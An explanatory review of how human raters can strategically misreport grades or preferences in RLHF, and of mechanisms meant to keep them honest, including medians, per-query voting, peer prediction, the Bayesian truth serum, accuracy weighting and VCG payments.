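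Raters whose honest grades would not be trimmed can still gain by exaggerating. With grades of 4, 4, 1, 3 and 2, dropping one from each end leaves a mean of 3. If the rater who thinks the output deserves a 2 writes 0, the rule drops the 0 and keeps the 1, so the result falls to 2.67. That is a slightly smaller change than the 0.4 points by which the plain mean would fall. The remaining incentive fits the exaggeration that Louis and colleagues saw at most levels of trimming.

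HelpSteer2's practice of averaging the closest three of five grades looks similar but behaves differently, because those three may all come from one end of the range. With rounding, these five grades become a 4. If the rater who wrote 3 had written 2, the closest three would have been 1, 2 and 2, and the recorded grade would have been 2. A rater who thinks the answer deserves a 3, and would rather see it graded too low than too high, therefore gains by writing 2. Jennings and colleagues show that under any strategyproof rule, changing one grade by a point can't move the result by more than a point.

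## Training methods designed to resist strategic raters

A median can protect a single output's score from strategic raters, but a reward model uses every judgment to score many outputs. Two recent papers look for training methods under which raters gain nothing by misreporting, even if they care how the finished model behaves. Both assume that raters choose between pairs of outputs or report their preferences directly, so neither deals with grades. Their methods differ, but both ignore how strongly each rater feels.

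### How one rater can mislead a reward model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and three co-authors, describes each output by a list of features, such as how cautious or how detailed it is. A rater's utility for an output is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights, which are the rater's parameters, differ from person to person. Each rater sees a fixed set of pairs and picks one output from each, with probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater answers as if they had different parameters. The developer wants the policy with the highest average utility across raters.

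Suppose two raters have parameters (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each cares about a different feature. Output A has features (1/2, 1/2) and output B has (3/4, 0). The first rater can get B chosen by answering as if their parameters were (1, −1).

| | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 | |
| Second rater's true utility | 1/2 | 0 | |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 | A |
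| First rater's utility according to the false report | 0 | 3/4 | |
| Total with the false report | 1/2 | 3/4 | B |

The first rater's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second rater's falls from 1/2 to 0. The first rater lies in the same way as a voter who marks down a rival, keeping B ahead of A but exaggerating the gap between them. The rater can do this by choosing slightly differently, without writing down any parameters. On this pair, a rater with the true parameters would pick B 56% of the time, and one with the false parameters would pick it 68% of the time.

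A rater can use the same trick on a method that protects the worst-off rater. Suppose the second rater's parameters are (1/2, 1/2). A then gives both raters 1/2, while B gives the second rater only 3/8, so the method chooses A. If the first rater again answers as if their parameters were (1, −1), A appears to give them 0, and the method switches to B.

The proof that one rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad uses a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten raters each get a utility of 0.1 from output A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. A is far better, with a total utility of 1 against 0.01. B also rhymes, but none of the raters care about that. If the ten report their mild preferences honestly and the eleventh pretends to care about rhyme as much as the method allows, B's apparent total can pass A's. The eleventh rater then gains 0.01,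 and the other ten lose 0.1 each.

### Why strategyproof methods can do badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. For 1,000 raters, that is 0.1%.

The proof turns elections into training problems. Each candidate becomes an output with its own feature, so raters can rank the outputs in any order. Each rater gets a utility of 1 from their favourite, slightly less than 1 from their second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under such a rule either one voter decides every outcome or only two candidates can ever win.

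Both kinds of rule can do very badly. Suppose a rule always picks the first rater's favourite output, and the other four raters consider that output worthless. Those four share a different favourite, which is the first rater's close second choice. The rule's pick gives a total utility of 1, while the other output would have given almost 5. A rule that always chooses between the same two outputs does even worse when all five raters consider both nearly worthless.

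Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each of five raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to everyone else, and all five value the same compromise at 0.99. A lottery that picks a random rater's favourite never picks the compromise, so the total value is 1 instead of 4.95. Gibbard's 1978 theorem also allows lotteries that sometimes choose between two fixed outputs, but when there are many possible compromises, at least one of them has almost no chance of being in the pair the lottery uses.

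The same lottery shows that the limit can't be lowered if no output has negative utility for anyone. Each rater has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite output, so the expected total utility is at least 1/k of the sum of all the raters' highest utilities. No policy can exceed that sum.

This worst case depends on raters being able to rank the outputs in any order. A developer may do better if raters' preferences or the available policies have some structure.

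### The median of each rater's parameters

Kleine Buening and his co-authors propose a five-step method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of parameters that best explains a rater's choices.

1. Estimate each rater's parameters separately, using only that rater's choices.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of parameters that the choices do not rule out. This range shrinks as the rater judges more pairs.
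3. Take one set of parameters from each rater's range and find the median weight for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a range of medians.
4. Score each policy by its utility under the least favourable of those medians.
5. Choose the policy with the best score.

The pessimism in the fourth step guards against policies that look good only because of errors in the estimates.

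Suppose three raters put weights of 3, 1 and −2 on caution, and the developer knows these weights exactly. The median is 1, which is positive, so the method makes the model as cautious as possible. The first rater could claim a weight of 30, or the third a weight of −20, without changing the result. Only the median's sign matters, and that depends on whether most raters want more caution or less. With exact estimates and an odd number of raters, the method is therefore a majority vote on each feature.

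This method works only if the developer can set each feature independently. Kleine Buening and his co-authors assume that the average feature values of the available policies fill a box, so that any level of one feature can be combined with any level of another. The method avoids the 1/k limit because each feature then becomes a separate choice between two extremes, and no rater gains by lying in a majority vote between two options.

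Real features often conflict. For example, a model can't be both as brief and as thorough as possible. Choosing among a few outputs also breaks the assumption, because making one output more likely makes the others less likely. Suppose outputs A and B each have their own feature, so a rater's weight on that feature is the rater's utility for the output. Three raters value A at 3, 5 and 0, and B at 4, 0 and 1. The medians are 3 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. The first rater prefers B and can make it win by claiming that A is worth 0, which lowers A's median to 0. A voter can change the winner under majority judgment in the same way. The new method's guarantee doesn't even cover the two-rater example that opened the paper's case against existing methods.

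When the assumption does hold, what a rater can gain by misreporting is, with high probability and ignoring logarithms, at most a constant times

κ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs the rater judges. Judging four times as many pairs halves the limit. The factor κ measures how well those pairs cover the policies that might result. It has to take in every possible policy, since a false report could steer training anywhere. Raters can't influence κ, because it depends on which pairs they see and not on how they answer.

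The gain from exaggerating isn't exactly zero, because the developer has to estimate the parameters. If a rater's true weight on caution is 0.1, the developer might estimate a range from −0.1 to 0.3. Because the method is pessimistic, it may then use a negative weight, but the rater can move the whole range above zero by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if each rater has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, that strategy may exaggerate the size of a weight but never reverses its sign. The policy then has the same guarantee as when everybody is honest, so the method makes exaggeration mostly harmless but doesn't prevent it.

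Under the guarantee, the policy falls short of the best average utility by at most the sum of two terms. The first is a constant times √(d/k), where k is the number of raters. The second is another constant times k × √(d/n), where n is the number of pairs each rater judges, times a measure of how well those pairs cover the best policy. Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, because each rater's estimate adds its own error. With four times as many raters, the first term halves, but the second halves only if each rater judges 64 times as many pairs.

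The first part also relies on the median of the raters' parameters approaching their mean as more raters join. The preprint's proof assumes this holds for any distribution without extreme outliers, but it fails when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters put a weight of −1 on caution and 40% put a weight of 4 on it. The mean is 1 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The method would make the model as incautious as possible, although more caution would raise average utility. The claim that the method approaches the best policy therefore seems to hold only if opinions are roughly symmetric.

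### Adding up a model's effects

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also describe outputs by features and raters by weights. They ask how a developer should combine the weights, leaving aside how to estimate them. In their model, the finished AI system faces a stream of queries, each a choice between two options. They measure a rater's welfare as the utility the rater gains compared with a system that decides every query by coin toss.

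One method summarizes everything the system does in an impact vector. For each query, it subtracts one half from the system's probability of choosing the first option, then multiplies the result by the first option's features minus the second's. The impact vector is the average of these products over all queries.

Suppose a system faces two equally common queries, and the features are detail and caution.

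| Query | First option minus second (detail, caution) | Chance of choosing the first | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 90% | 0.4 × (2, 0) = (0.8, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 30% | −0.2 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, −0.2) |
| **Average** | | | **(0.5, −0.1)** |

A rater with weights of 1 on detail and 2 on caution has a welfare of 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.1) = 0.3. A rater with weights of −1 and 1 has a welfare of −0.6, so they would prefer the coin. The values 0.5 and −0.1 are the only information about the system needed to calculate either rater's welfare.

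A small change to a model's parameters can affect welfare in complicated ways, but welfare is just a weighted sum of the numbers in the impact vector. The possible impact vectors form a convex set, so any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each impact inside the set's boundary corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's parameters, apart from parameters that make no difference to any query. A developer can therefore choose the effects first and then find the model that produces them. Impacts on the boundary, where the system always responds to a query in the same way, can be approached but not reached.

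### A vote on each query

To stop raters from overstating how much they care, Wojtowicz and colleagues reduce each rater's preferences to a yes-or-no vote on every query. They allow any rule for combining the votes, as long as an extra vote for an option never makes it less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote always decides the query.

Suppose three raters value the first option over the second by 1, 1 and −10. These numbers add up to −8, so the second option wins. One of the first two raters could reverse this by reporting 20 instead of 1. In a majority vote, the first option would win two to one whether that rater reported 1 or 20.

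A rater's welfare is a sum over queries, and their vote on one query affects only that query's term. The honest vote maximizes each term, and therefore the sum, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening et al. needed features that a developer could set independently, whereas here the queries are independent by construction. This argument assumes that the system only ever chooses between two options, but a chatbot composing an answer chooses among an enormous number.

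One of these voting rules is random dictatorship. For each query, the system picks a rater at random and does what that rater would want, so an option with 70% of the votes has a 70% chance of being chosen. The developer doesn't have to run a lottery or keep a separate model for each rater. One ordinary model that makes its choices with suitable probabilities can give every rater the same average welfare as the lottery would, or come as close to that as the developer likes.

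Random dictatorship can lose nearly all the available welfare when a few people feel very strongly and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. It has no guaranteed minimum share of 1/k here, because Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to the coin toss, so some raters' losses can cancel out others' gains.

### The cost in four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss using people's choices about who should receive a kidney, where a food charity should send donations, whom a self-driving car should spare in trolley problems, and which of two chatbot answers was better. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people and the food data from 19 people connected with the charity. The table compares random dictatorship with a system that maximizes total welfare using full information about everyone's preferences.

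| Domain | Choices the fitted preferences predict correctly | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the average gap between the share of people who favour the more popular option and the share who favour the other. A margin of 0.60 corresponds to an 80–20 split. Random dictatorship loses less welfare when people agree more. The trolley figure is the least reliable, because the preferences behind it predict only 60% of a person's choices, which is barely better than guessing.

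The researchers also tested whether their simple weighted sums distorted the results. They let each feature's value follow a curve, which clearly improved predictions only for kidneys, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. In all four domains, a developer who used the simple version would lose at most 4% of welfare if the curved version were true.

The losses are the welfare given up for strategyproofness when everyone is honest. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not simulate strategic raters, so their figures don't show whether a method that raters can manipulate would lose more. They also give no figures for a majority vote on each query, which is just as strategyproof. On a query where opinion splits 80–20 and everyone cares equally, random dictatorship loses 40% of the possible welfare by siding with the minority a fifth of the time, while a majority vote would lose none. Majority voting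 does worse than random dictatorship when the minority cares much more, so which rule is better depends on how strongly raters care, which neither rule takes into account.

Some people in the chatbot data did worse than under a coin toss, whether the system used random dictatorship, standard RLHF or the rule that maximizes total welfare. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for each person and maximizing total welfare subject to that minimum. But this again relies on reported intensities, so a rater could probably gain by pretending to be close to the minimum, much as a rater can fool a method that protects the worst-off.

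### How intensity returns through choice frequencies

Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same framework to analyze standard RLHF, which pools everyone's pairwise choices. They prove that each rater gets the same average welfare from it as from a system that answers every query by copying a randomly picked rater's choice, provided the training queries come in the same proportions as those the finished system will face.

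If raters always choose the option they prefer, copying a random rater's choice amounts to a vote on each query, and standard RLHF is strategyproof without special safeguards. If each rater also supplies the same share of the choices on every query, standard RLHF is exactly random dictatorship.

People aren't perfectly consistent, however. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who values the first option 0.5 more than the second picks it 62% of the time, and one who values it 3 more picks it 95% of the time. The system infers how strong a preference is from how often the rater picks each option, so a rater can exaggerate a preference by picking the favored option more often. If three raters each supply a third of the choices and the one with the mild preference always picks the first option, that option's share of all the choices rises by about 13 percentage points, and the system chooses it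 more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater always gains by exaggerating further, so there is no best report.

A rater who names the answer they prefer every time is presumably doing what the developer asked. This counts as misreporting only because, under the model's assumptions, people with mild preferences waver. The incentive to misreport also weakens as raters become more decisive. In the kidney study, people answered repeated questions differently 6.9% of the time, so for that kind of choice, at least, real raters may be fairly close to the strategyproof case.

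If raters see the same query several times, a developer could keep only the option each rater chose most often. A rater who picked the first option seven times out of ten would then count the same as one who picked it all ten times.

### Why the use of the scores matters

In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that pooled RLHF ranks outputs as a Borda count would, by how often each beats another output drawn at random. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Under this equation, the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for each output must equal its average win rate in the data. An output with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by win rate. This result requires that each output has its own score and that the developer knows how often raters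 prefer each output to every other.

The Borda count is easy to manipulate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists vulnerability to manipulation among the problems that RLHF inherits from voting. This is compatible with the finding that RLHF is strategyproof when raters are consistent, because the two results assume different uses of the scores.

Take five consistent raters and three outputs. Three raters rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A.

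| Average win rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Two of A's supporters claim that C beats B | 60% | 50% | 40% |

If the developer uses only the highest-scoring output, the lie changes the winner from B to A, as A's supporters wanted.

Suppose instead that the system is given each of the three pairs equally often and chooses with the probabilities it has learned. It picks A 40% of the time, whether or not anyone lies. The lie lowers B's share from 47% to 33% and raises C's from 13% to 27%. The liars prefer B to C, so lying leaves them worse off.

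RLHF usually trains a policy to favour high-scoring outputs, often strongly, so it is probably closer to choosing the highest-scoring output overall than to choosing between two outputs at a time. If so, raters who care about the policy have a reason to lie, as they do when they grade outputs.

Later work has mostly examined how the Borda reading affects honest raters. Halpern and colleagues describe a problem with near-copies, which language models produce in large numbers. Suppose four of five raters rank the outputs A, B, C and the fifth ranks them B, C, A. A wins 80% of its comparisons and B wins 60%. If the set contains four almost identical versions of C, B's win rate rises to 84% and B overtakes A, although no rater's ranking has changed. Someone who controls which outputs raters see could exploit this without submitting any false judgments. Giving less weight to outputs that have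 many near-copies reduces the effect, but the developer must first decide which outputs count as similar.

Many developers replace individual raters' choices with the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the scores. That turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks outputs by how many other outputs they beat. In the five-rater example, A would win if everyone reported honestly, because three of the five prefer it to both B and C.

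Other methods avoid scores. Nash learning from human feedback is meant to find a policy whose outputs people would prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. Let η measure how consistently raters choose. Halpern and colleagues report that when η is large, the best policy can have about η times the average utility of the Borda winner, and perhaps more. With Nash learning, this ratio is at most about η/2, and no method can guarantee a smaller one if each rater judges only one pair.

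### Using these ideas with grades

Raters who give grades report directly how strongly they prefer an output, so neither strategyproofness result covers graded feedback as developers normally use it. The extensions below are inferences from the two papers.

The simplest way to apply query-by-query voting is to keep only the order of each rater's grades. Grades of 4, 3 and 0 for outputs A, B and C give the same pairwise choices as grades of 4, 1 and 0, so marking B down to 1 has no effect. If the rater marked B down to 0, they would lose their vote between B and C. A rater who wants to influence every pair would therefore keep all three outputs in their true order, which gives them a reason to use the middle of the scale.

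Converting grades into pairwise votes works only for outputs that the same person has graded, and a five-point scale often produces ties. HelpSteer2-Preference's raters often preferred one of two answers with equal grades, and the conversion would lose those preferences. It would also give an objection to a dangerous error the same weight as a slight dislike of the style. The developer would still have to keep the pairs separate when using the votes, because fitting scores to them and choosing the output with the highest score would bring back the incentives of a Borda count.

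A developer taking the same approach with HelpSteer3-Preference, where raters grade pairs of answers, would record only which answer each rater preferred, because a strategic rater with a slight preference could give the top grade.

Grades could also replace pairwise choices in the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. The developer would estimate each rater's weights from how their grades vary with the features, then take medians as before. A rater who adds a point to every grade would gain no influence, because the weights depend only on differences between grades. Honest grades would probably give more precise estimates than the same number of pairwise choices. The developer would still need many grades from each rater, and features that can vary independently.

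## Paying and weighting raters for honest grades

A developer can pay raters according to how they grade, which isn't possible with voters in an election. It could therefore keep the mean rule and the middle grades, and make honest grading the rater's best choice. But the developer can't see what a rater really thinks of an output, so it needs something else to compare the grade with. Researchers have tried other raters' reports, facts that emerge later, and the grade's effect on everyone else.

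### Pay that depends on other raters' reports

Like a bonus for agreement, peer prediction compares raters with one another, but it accounts for how a rater's own opinion affects what they expect others to think. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes that the employer turn each report into a forecast of what another rater will say, and pay more for a more accurate forecast.

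Suppose 80% of outputs are good, and raters like 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, a rater who likes an output should think another rater will like it with probability 0.85. For a rater who dislikes it, that probability is still 0.6, so a bonus for agreement would lead them to call the output good. Under peer prediction, the employer treats "good" as a forecast of 0.85 that another rater will say "good", treats "bad" as a forecast of 0.6, and pays one dollar minus the squared error.

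| Report | Pay if the other rater says good | Pay if the other rater says bad | Expected pay for a rater who likes the output | Expected pay for a rater who dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.98 | 0.28 | **0.87** | 0.70 |
| Bad | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.81 | **0.76** |

The honest report pays about six cents more in both cases, as long as the other rater is honest too. Miller and his co-authors proved that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no rater gains by being the only one to report dishonestly.

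There are other equilibria, though. If everyone writes "good" without reading anything, each rater earns 98 cents, while honest raters earn only 85 cents on average. Anyone who switches to "bad" when the others write "good" drops to 84 cents. Everyone writing "bad" is also an equilibrium, in which each rater earns 64 cents. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) confirms that early peer-prediction methods had uninformative equilibria that paid better than honesty.

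A method from *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) removes the reward for empty agreement. The employer takes the rate at which two raters agree on the same output and subtracts the rate at which their marks for different outputs happen to match. In the example, honest raters agree on the same output 76% of the time and match on different outputs 68% of the time, so they earn 0.08. Raters who always write "good" match 100% of the time on both and earn nothing, as do raters who toss coins. No equilibrium pays more than honest work, provided that raters treat all tasks alike. One does pay the same, as *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out. (Raters who all swapped the two labels would still earn 0.08.)

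That result assumes raters have only their own impressions to go on. Suppose half the outputs are long, and every rater marks long ones good and short ones bad. Two raters' grades then always match on the same output and match half the time on different outputs, so each rater earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, about six times as much as an honest rater.

An employer can break up such arrangements by having a trusted person grade some of the outputs, but then the peer comparison may be unnecessary. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that, for several peer-prediction methods, making honesty the best-paid equilibrium requires at least as many of these checks as a simpler scheme that ignores the other raters' reports.

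Experimental results are mixed. In one laboratory study that *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* discusses, participants told the truth more often for fixed pay than for peer-prediction pay. However, reporting took them almost no effort, and they had not been told that honesty was an equilibrium. Fixed pay might do worse for grading long answers, which is tiring.

### The Bayesian truth serum

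Miller's method requires the employer to know probabilities such as 0.85 and 0.6. The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, gets them from the raters. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer's score is

log(share of raters who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Answers that turn out more common than people predicted score well. A rater who dislikes an output takes their own dislike as evidence that others will dislike it, while raters who like it expect less dislike. The first rater therefore expects "bad" to be more common than the group predicts.

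In the same example with a large panel, a rater who dislikes the output thinks there is a 60% chance that it really is bad. If it is, 60% of the panel will say so, although the panel's average prediction is 27%. "Bad" then scores 0.80 and "good" scores −0.54. If the output is good, "bad" scores −0.50 and "good" scores 0.09. The rater therefore expects to score 0.28 by answering "bad" and −0.29 by answering "good", so it is better to answer honestly, even though this rater still expects most people to like the output.

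Under the Bayesian truth serum, if everyone writes "good" and predicts that everyone will, each rater scores log 1, or zero, which is less than honest raters score on average. But the serum still has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as much as honesty, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024).

The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse pool can compensate when starting beliefs differ, but many grading panels have only three people. Raters also gain less from honesty when everyone already knows how opinion is divided, a limit that *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) traces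 to Prelec's original paper. Showing raters the running averages would therefore weaken the serum.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested whether the truth serum could keep people honest when they had a reason to lie. They showed 133 people 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognized. Some participants also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to know. Under truth-serum pay, the third of participants with the highest scores won $25, while in the other groups the winners were chosen at random. The table shows the share of invented items that people claimed to recognize.

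| | No bonus for claiming | Ten cents per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random prize | 20% | 42% |
| Truth-serum prize | 14% | 14% |

The bonus doubled false claims under the random prize and had no effect under the serum. But Weaver and Prelec had deliberately made honesty worth more than the bonus. The prize was worth $8.33 on average, while claiming every item would have earned only about $4.17 extra.

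In a later experiment, 27 people received no explanation of the pay but saw their payment after each answer. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so raters may not need to understand the formula to respond to it.

A prize for the top third creates another problem, because the theory concerns average scores and a rater close to the cut-off may prefer to gamble on a dishonest grade. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that without strong assumptions, no existing peer-prediction method keeps raters honest under every payment rule that rises with the score. Their new method does so for reports with two possible values.

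A rater who cares about the model compares the lost pay with what a false grade is worth to them. In the first example, lying costs just over six cents when a perfect forecast earns a dollar. If a rater would give up $5 to see a bad output marked good, the employer would have to multiply the pay by 80 to make honesty the better choice. Even after subtracting a constant so that the lowest possible payment is zero, honest raters would cost about $46 per grade. In a pool of 1,000, one rater usually has too little influence for a false grade to be worth close to $5, so a loss of a few cents may be enough to deter lying. This kind of pay is therefore cheapest where strategic grading is the smallest threat, and its main use may be to discourage carelessness.

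### Weights that depend on past accuracy

For some tasks, the right answer eventually becomes known. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) give the example of a navigation app that asks drivers whether a road is congested and later checks their reports against pavement sensors.

In each round of their method, workers see pairs of answers from a model and report, as a number from 0 to 1, how likely the first answer is to be right. The platform takes a weighted average of the reports and fine-tunes the model on it. Once the platform learns which answers were right, it updates every worker's weight:

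new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α sets how harshly it treats errors. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. Hao and Duan assume that workers want as much total weight as possible over all the rounds, because weight brings influence or pay.

A worker who thinks the first answer has a 60% chance of being right has an expected squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6, and 0.40 if they exaggerate to 1. If α is 0.1, the honest report multiplies their weight by 0.976 on average, compared with 0.96 for the exaggeration. After 100 such rounds, an honest worker's expected weight would be about five times an exaggerator's. Under this rule, a middle report is strictly better than either end of the scale, which is never true for a strategic voter in a large election.

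Not every reward for accuracy has this effect. Hao and Duan describe a rule that gives a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 to reports within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. The same worker could expect a weight of 0.3 from honestly reporting 0.6, but a weight of 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

The guarantee compares the weighted average with the most accurate single worker, whom the platform can identify only afterwards. Over T rounds with N workers, the average's total squared error exceeds that worker's by at most

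3 × √(T × ln N / 2).

With five workers and 500 rounds, the limit is about 60, or 0.12 per round. With 50,000 rounds, the limit per round falls to 0.012. Even if the platform records the wrong answer 5% of the time, a worker's best report differs from their real belief by at most 0.05.

In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. When only one worker reported in each round, the most accurate worker's share was close to 80% after 2,500 rounds. This was an easy test, since the best worker's reports were always within 0.1 of the truth and the others' were at least 0.45 away. At best, the others did slightly better than they would have by always answering 0.5, and they mostly did worse.

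Hao and Duan also fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 to tell whether a radio channel was busy, using data from about 500,000 transmissions. Their method beat every other method they tried. The "workers" were radio receivers with different levels of noise, so the experiment gives little evidence of how people would respond.

Hao and Duan (2024) introduced the update rule in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* and tested it with simulated raters of text summaries. In this version, the right answer is whichever summary customers turn out to prefer, and they treat a rater's own preference as the rater's belief about what customers will prefer. In practice the two can differ. A rater who likes the shorter summary but thinks 70% of customers will prefer the longer one gains the most weight by reporting 0.7 for the longer one, so the developer learns the rater's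 prediction instead of their preference.

The 2024 paper's surprising claim that the median is not truthful rests on its assumption that raters want their own report to be the one the system picks. Such raters will try to guess where the middle will be. This doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem, which covers raters who care about the result itself.

Weighting needs no money, but it works only if the same people return each round and the platform can check their answers. Hao and Duan say that such checks are unavailable for general tasks on sites such as Mechanical Turk. Treating the majority's answer as the truth does not solve the problem, because they prove that a common method of this kind, which estimates the right answer and each worker's reliability together, gives workers a reason to side with the majority.

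Raters who care about the finished model are a harder problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* criticizes the 2024 paper for assuming that raters want to influence the estimated preferences rather than the resulting policy. A rater who cares about the policy could report honestly for months to build up weight, then use that weight to influence the policy with a false report. Weight has no future value in the last round, so nothing discourages a lie then. If a rater with 90% of the weight reports 0 on a question where everyone else reports 0.6, the average falls to 0.06. With five equally weighted raters, it would fall only to 0.48.

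### Charging raters for their effect on others

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, which economists developed for auctions and public projects, start from the assumption that participants care about the result. Everyone reports how much each possible outcome is worth to them in money. The organizer picks the outcome with the highest total, as under the mean rule, and charges each participant

(the highest total the others could have had without them) − (the others' total under the chosen outcome).

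Suppose three raters report what three versions of a model are worth to them, in dollars.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Second rater | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Third rater | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| **Total** | **13** | **18** | **13** |
| Total without the first rater | 3 | 12 | 13 |

B wins. Without the first rater, C would have won and given the other two $13 of value instead of the $12 they get from B. The first rater therefore pays $1 and comes out $5 ahead. The other two raters pay nothing, because if either one were absent, B would still be at least as good as any other version for the remaining raters.

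The first rater could make A win by claiming that it is worth $20 and B nothing. But A gives the others only $3, so the charge would rise to $10, which is what A is worth to this rater, who would end up with nothing. In general, the charge leaves each rater with their own value plus everyone else's, minus an amount they can't affect. They do best when the total is as high as possible, and reporting honestly achieves that whatever the others report.

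Two raters who cooperate can defeat the rule. If both want A and both claim it is worth $100, A would still win if either one were absent, so neither pays anything. One person with two accounts could do the same.

Several researchers have adapted these payments to AI training. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) shows that its method of combining people's preferences maximizes a measure of total welfare, which allows VCG-style charges that keep feedback honest. Sun and colleagues designed payments that remove the incentive to misreport in the fine-tuning problem they studied.

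Calculating the charges could take a lot of computation. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) defines a participant's charge as the value the others would get from the policy best for them, minus the value they get from the policy in use. To apply this formula exactly, a developer with 1,000 raters would have to find 1,000 additional policies, each leaving out a different rater. Training also never finds the exact best policy, but that need not ruin the scheme. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) proves for a similar problem that a nearly optimal choice leaves only a limited incentive to lie. The participants in that problem are advertisers, who are used to putting a price on influence.

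Raters may find it hard to put a dollar value on a model's behaviour. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) avoid asking for dollar values. They consider a grid operator that pays households to shift their electricity use, and they estimate each household's costs from its choices between pairs of options. Answering four times as many questions roughly halves the most a household can gain by lying. If ten features determine the costs, each household has to answer more than 55 questions.

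Their method infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses, so it has to assume a level of consistency. If a household chose twice as consistently as assumed, its costs would appear twice as high. Grades would instead measure strength directly, but in units that don't convert into dollars, and a rater who values an output at ten times the top grade couldn't express that.

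### Are payments practical?

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* rejects payments as often impractical, so it uses medians instead. Hao and Duan objected in 2024 that payments involve complicated billing, and added in 2026 that settling a payment with mobile users for every question would be costly.

The objection is weaker than it sounds for contract raters, because many employers already tie their pay to checks on their work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats monitoring annotators and paying them for good work as two parts of one design problem, and *VickreyFeedback* (2024) proposes auctions to make preference data cheaper to collect. Peer prediction would replace one bonus formula with another. Even VCG wouldn't require raters to pay to work, because the employer could give each rater a flat fee and deduct the charge from it. The fee doesn't depend on the rater's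 reports, so it doesn't change the incentives. Low-paid workers who already find the standards unclear might still reasonably object to deductions they can't predict.

The objection has more force for chatbot users and for members of the public who help decide a model's values. Most users aren't paid for pressing a thumbs-down button, and they would stop pressing it if they were charged. Charging the public for influence would also favour the rich, since VCG measures how much people care by how much they would pay.

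Competitors and activists would be the hardest to deter. An activist may accept losing pay to promote a cause. VCG would charge a competitor for the harm its reports cause, but it also counts the competitor's gain from a worse model as a benefit like any other. If a rival honestly reported that ruining the model was worth $1 million to it, and users would lose only $900,000 in total, VCG would let the rival ruin the model for $900,000.
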